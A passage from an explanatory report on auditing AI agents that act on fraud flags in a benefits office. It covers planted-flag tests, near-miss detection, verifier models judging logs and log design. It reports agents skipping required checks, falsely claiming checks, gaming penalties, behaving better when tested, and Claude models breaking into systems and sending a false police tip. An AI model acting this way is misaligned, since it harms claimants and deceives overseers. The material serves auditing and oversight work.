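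The simulator should sometimes remove decisive records, and it has to do so equally often in true and false cases. Otherwise the agent could learn to treat a missing record as evidence. Missing records also give the agent a reason to refer a case to a person, and an agent that referred every case would never act prematurely. Each referral should therefore carry a penalty that reflects the person's time and the claimant's wait.

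An agent could also cheat the penalties in other ways. It could avoid the penalty for premature action by placing a "temporary" hold and never lifting it, or by asking another agent to stop the payment. The simulator should therefore count the harm to the claimant for each day without money, whichever agent caused it. An agent could avoid the penalty for needless checks by opening a thousand files with one query, so that penalty should depend on the records opened rather than the number of calls. It could also skip a check and write that it had made one, so the score should come from the log of tool calls. Sin and colleagues' reward ignores the agent's stated belief for the same reason.

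The exact posterior can be calculated only in a simulation, where the error rates are known. In a real office, they would have to be estimated by investigating samples of flags, and a source's errors may change after training. If the simulator treats an employer's confirmation as independent when the employer is reading from the same faulty record, the agent will learn to trust that confirmation. Saeidi and colleagues' mixed results outside retail are also a reason to train on many kinds of work, since an agent that has learned to question payroll matches may not question a flag about a missing return flight.

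## How to audit whether agents check before they act

An agent that learned to check flags in a simulator may stop doing so in a real office, where the records look different and nobody scores each decision. Before deployment, an auditor can test the agent with planted false flags. After deployment, the auditor can read its logs to see what it looked up before each action, and track what happened to the people it acted against.

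### Planted false flags

In a planted-flag test, an auditor invents case files, attaches false flags to some and true flags to the rest, and records what the agent does with each. The true flags are necessary because an agent that rejected every flag would catch all the false ones without checking.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones. Depending on the model, agents broke a policy in 54 to 59 of the risky cases and made mistakes in 2 to 8 of the safe ones. But the agents could not see the facts that decided these cases, such as who the recipient of a document was, so the results reflect missing information more than carelessness. To test whether an agent checks, the auditor has to put the deciding fact somewhere the agent can look it up.

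The false flags should also differ in how they went wrong. *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) tests scientific workflows with six kinds of case, which would also suit a benefits office:

| Kind of case | Version for a payroll flag |
|---|---|
| Clean | She has the job, and every record agrees |
| Harmless difference | One file gives her pay by the week and another by the month, but the amounts agree |
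| Silent error | A clerk mistyped her pay, and the wrong figure looks plausible |
| Outdated record | The payroll file is last quarter's copy, and she has since left |
| Shared source | A second database copied the same wrong number |
| Late correction | The employer withdraws the record after the office has stopped her benefit |

A test also has to trigger the safeguard it is meant to assess. In the same project, one automatic trigger for extra validation never fired in 120 development runs or 60 calibration runs, because the errors measured by routine checks stayed below its threshold. Those runs couldn't show whether the extra validation would have helped.

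An agent with a perfect score on a small test may still fail often enough to matter. If it catches all 50 planted false flags, its real failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, because the 95% upper confidence limit after *n* tests without a failure is roughly 3/*n*. In an office that receives 10,000 false flags a year, a 6% failure rate would mean about 600 wrongful actions.

The auditor should grade the steps as well as the answer. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a tool that tests agents each time developers build their software, looks for missing, repeated, reordered or forbidden steps. In its main example, an agent may look up a product only by going directly to its catalog entry. An agent that searches the catalog first gives the right description but breaks the rule. The people in charge of the workflow decide whether the extra search matters and write their decision into the test.

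Planted flags cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. Before HMRC knew about the gap in the border data, it would probably not have invented a test case about a mother who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin. An agent may also behave better if it recognizes a test. An office can reduce this risk by putting invented cases in the live queue and intercepting the agent's action before it reaches the payment system.

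### Right results without the required check

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich and colleagues, 2026) concerns agents that skip a check and get away with it. As Lin and colleagues summarize the paper, agents can bypass a policy check and still reach the correct final state. An auditor can find these cases in the logs:

1. Keep only the runs that ended correctly.
2. Pick out every successful call that changed something, such as a refund or a new booking.
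3. List the lookups that the policy requires before that change.
4. Count the change as a near miss if any of those lookups is missing from the earlier part of the log.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) used this method on airline and retail tasks. It compared two safeguards against a standard agent. PolicyGuard is a second agent that verifies proposed actions, while the paper's own system guides the agent through the whole workflow.

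| Set-up | Near misses, airline | Near misses, retail |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| With PolicyGuard | 32.5% | 47.3% |
| With PolicyGuide | 15.6% | 34.7% |

In retail runs that an ordinary benchmark would count as successes, the standard agent made almost half of its changes without a required lookup. Comparisons between rows are less certain because each set-up succeeded in a different set of runs.

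All three scored 0% in telecom, but according to the paper, the measure saturates there, so the zeros don't show that their procedures were equally good. If every run satisfies the list of required lookups, auditors can't use the list to tell a careful agent from a careless one. For a payroll flag, a useful list would require checking the amount, the person's access to the money and the period, as the 1988 Computer Matching Act does.

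### Lookups that prove little

An agent can open a required document and still not have the evidence it needs. In one *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) case, an agent had to check the year's total of cross-border data transfers against a policy and its ledger before sending members' data abroad. The agent read an out-of-date version of the policy in its first turn. That version mentioned a change log, which the agent could have opened with the same tool but did not. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had read the policy would have passed this run. Of 36 runs on this case, 15 were harmful.

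Agents also misuse documents they have read. *CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests healthcare administration, measured what share of the relevant handbook policies an agent had opened. In failures where the agent's answer contradicted the policy text, it had opened 66.4% of them. In failures where it misread or broke a policy, it had opened only 18.5%. A search for unopened policies would therefore find many of the second kind of failure but fewer of the first.

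The log is better evidence of whether an agent checked than the agent's own account. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) calls agents' self-reports the least reliable part of the record. In the paper, some agents ran a check and ignored the result, while others skipped it and carried on as if it had passed.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out that a workflow can pass every individual check and still break the policy as a whole. Suppose an agent needs approval for refunds above $100 and pays a customer $450 in five refunds of $90. Each refund passes, so an auditor has to add them up to see the problem.

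### When a language model reads the log

Developers increasingly use a second language model to judge logs, since people can't read them all. This verifier may accept the agent's claims too easily. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes an agent that claimed a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference. The verifier approved the payment, but the booking system refused it because the balance was too low. Because the refused payment changed nothing, the task still counted as a success. The verifier could also be too strict. It once rejected a customer's clear confirmation because it was not the literal word "yes".

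A verifier often gets a shortened log, too. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (November 2026), Sheshanarayana and Goli measured how much this affects its verdicts. They had seven models each judge 2,203 agent runs and pairs of runs from four benchmarks, first from the full record and then from three reduced versions. The table counts only verdicts that were correct with the full record.

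| What the verifier saw | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| Several small operations shown as one larger action | 31.0% |
| Another agent's result without the steps behind it | 30.9% |
| Recent steps, with a marker in place of earlier ones | 20.3% |

A verifier could lose a correct verdict by giving a wrong one or none at all. Verifiers that answered directly gave more wrong verdicts, while those that first had to assess the visible evidence declined to decide more often. On one benchmark, with small operations merged in both cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 18.3% of its correct verdicts when it answered directly and 33.2% when it first had to assess the evidence. The higher rate isn't necessarily worse, because a person can decide when a verdict is missing, but a wrong verdict may go unnoticed.

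When the researchers restored the full record, the verifiers recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, more than they did when simply asked again. An office that shortens its logs should keep the originals where the verifier can reach them.

The study may understate the danger of written summaries, because its shortest version of the record replaced the early steps with a marker instead of rewriting them. A verifier can notice a gap more easily than a false statement, such as the "authorized" that appeared in Hu's memory notes. A full record doesn't guarantee a good verdict either. Given one, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a balanced accuracy (which gives each type of case equal weight) of only 64.8% on the same benchmark.

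A verifier also can't find problems in logs it never receives. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator.

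The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan picked out. The review found no other case as severe. A random sample of the remaining 472 million would give some idea of what the scan missed.

### Precision from a random sample

Logs can show that an agent gathered evidence, but not that its decision was right. To find that out, an office can draw flags at random and investigate each one fully, whether or not anyone complained. Suppose it draws 400 and finds that 120 are false. The estimated precision is 280/400, or 70%, and the 95% interval is

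0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 400) = 0.70 ± 0.045,

or about 65.5% to 74.5%. The interval is nearly the same whether the office has 20,000 flags or two million.

Appeals can't replace this sample because they can make the error rate look much lower or higher than it is. Suppose the office acted on 10,000 such flags and 3,000 were false, an error rate of 30%. If 5% of the wronged people appeal and all of them win, the office overturns 150 decisions, which makes its error rate look like 1.5%. If another 50 people appeal and lose, 75% of appeals succeed, which makes most of the office's decisions look wrong.

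Many wronged people never appeal. In Michigan, state staff eventually overturned about 44,000 unemployment fraud findings that nobody had appealed. In Britain, HMRC told the National Audit Office that complaints and compensation over the child benefit checks had stayed low. By April 2026, HMRC had compensated 51 people, or about one in 280 of the eligible families whose payments it had stopped.

Some flags in the sample may stay unresolved. If 240 of the 400 prove true, 120 prove false and 40 people can't be reached, precision could be anywhere from 60% to 70% before allowing for sampling error. An office that counted the 40 as true would again be treating a lack of response as evidence that the flags were right.

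Small groups should be sampled at a higher rate. About 3.5% of HMRC's first rollout cases were in Northern Ireland, so a random sample of 400 would contain about 14 of them. An auditor could instead draw 100 cases from Northern Ireland and weight the results by region when calculating the national figure. The auditor should also sample flags that the agent dropped, since an agent can look precise by acting only on the easiest cases.

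### Time and harm

An office should also measure how long it takes to correct a mistake, counting from the wrongful action rather than the complaint. The figures should include cases that are still open. If 90 families get their money back after two weeks and 10 are still waiting after twenty, the average for closed cases is two weeks, which leaves out the worst-affected families. The share still waiting after two, four and eight weeks would be more useful.

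HMRC focused its performance measures more on compliance results than on what happened to claimants. It had no figure for the average time it took to restore payments, though it knew it had automatically restored them to around 40% of eligible claimants by mid-November 2025.

Some harm is easy to add up, such as how much money was withheld and for how many weeks. The office has to ask people about the rest. It could phone 200 people, drawn at random from everyone wrongly flagged, including those who never asked for compensation, to estimate how many missed rent or borrowed money.

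### Changes to the flags and changes to the check

An audit describes the system as it was that day. The number of flags is a poor warning of later change. HMRC found that the match rate hardly moved when the Home Office widened its search to five years. The office should also track the age of the evidence, the region and the type of record behind its flags. Each flag should include the version of the system and data that produced it. In the outdated-record cases in *Structure Before Intelligence*, the controller detects the problem from the record of where the data came from, rather than from its checks on the results.

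A small weekly sample can show whether precision has fallen. If an office fully investigates 50 flags a week and precision is normally 70%, it expects to confirm 35. It could investigate further whenever it confirms 28 or fewer. That would happen in about one week in 40 if precision were still 70%, and in about 84% of weeks if precision fell to 50%.

Removing or postponing a check needs prior approval, much as a matching agreement needs approval from the Data Integrity Boards. The request should state which errors the check catches and how many people it protects. For HMRC's payroll check, the pilot had already put that number at 527. Changing an AI agent's model or shortening its prompt can remove a check without anyone deciding to remove it, so either change should trigger a new planted-flag test.

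One named person should make that decision and have the power to stop the agent. HMRC's child benefit scheme had no such person. HMRC has since set up new oversight and plans formal risk assessments of its compliance work that uses Home Office data. That person should answer for wrongful actions as well as savings, because someone judged only on savings has little reason to keep a check that reduces the number of cases.

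### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

An AI agent can also be the source of a false flag. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall someone near the scene who matched the description. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

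The police department marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why, so this does not show that anyone checked the tip. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the message asked the police to get in touch but that the model had left the name and contact fields blank, which would have made the tip hard to check.

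Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases with others in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw or got around restrictions. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies involved. It has also restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

Anthropic did not find the tip until September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

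An ordinary audit that checked the logs only for logins, new accounts and purchases would have missed the AI-written tip. Anthropic's instructions banned those actions, along with entering personal data and making destructive submissions, but they didn't mention ordinary forms. The police couldn't be expected to complain either, because they didn't know the tip existed. A developer could catch such cases sooner by reviewing a daily list of everything its agents send to outsiders. Each message should also identify the sender as an AI and give contact details for whoever runs it.

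### What a log must record

An outsider should be able to reconstruct a decision from the log without asking the agent or the staff what happened. For a woman whose Social Security number appears on a payroll, the log would need at least the following:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The flag as it arrived, its source and version, and its verification status | March payroll match, employed, not verified |
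| The policy and the agent's model and instructions at the time | Policy of March 1: confirm amount, access and period |
| Every lookup, with the time, the query, the record it returned and the person it concerns | 10:02, employer's file: same number, different date of birth |
| Lookups that failed or returned nothing | 10:04, address register unavailable |
| The decision, the evidence for it and who had authority to make it | 10:05, referred to a caseworker under the policy |
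| The exact action and the system's reply | No change to the payment |
| Later notices, replies, appeals and corrections, with dates | March 9, caseworker dismisses the flag |

The software that runs the tools should write the log entries, so that the agent can't edit them. The entry for each lookup must name the person it concerns, as in the Evidence Ledger, because one person's payslip isn't evidence about someone else. Even a complete log shows only what information the agent had and what it did, not which information it relied on.

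The office can test the log by giving an outsider the entries for 20 past decisions and asking what information the agent had about each person before it acted. If the outsider can't tell, the log is incomplete.

Such a log holds a lot of private information about people who did nothing wrong, so the office should restrict who can read it and set a date for deleting it. That date should fall after the deadline for challenging the decision. Otherwise people could find, as some Robodebt recipients did, that the records they need for a challenge no longer exist.
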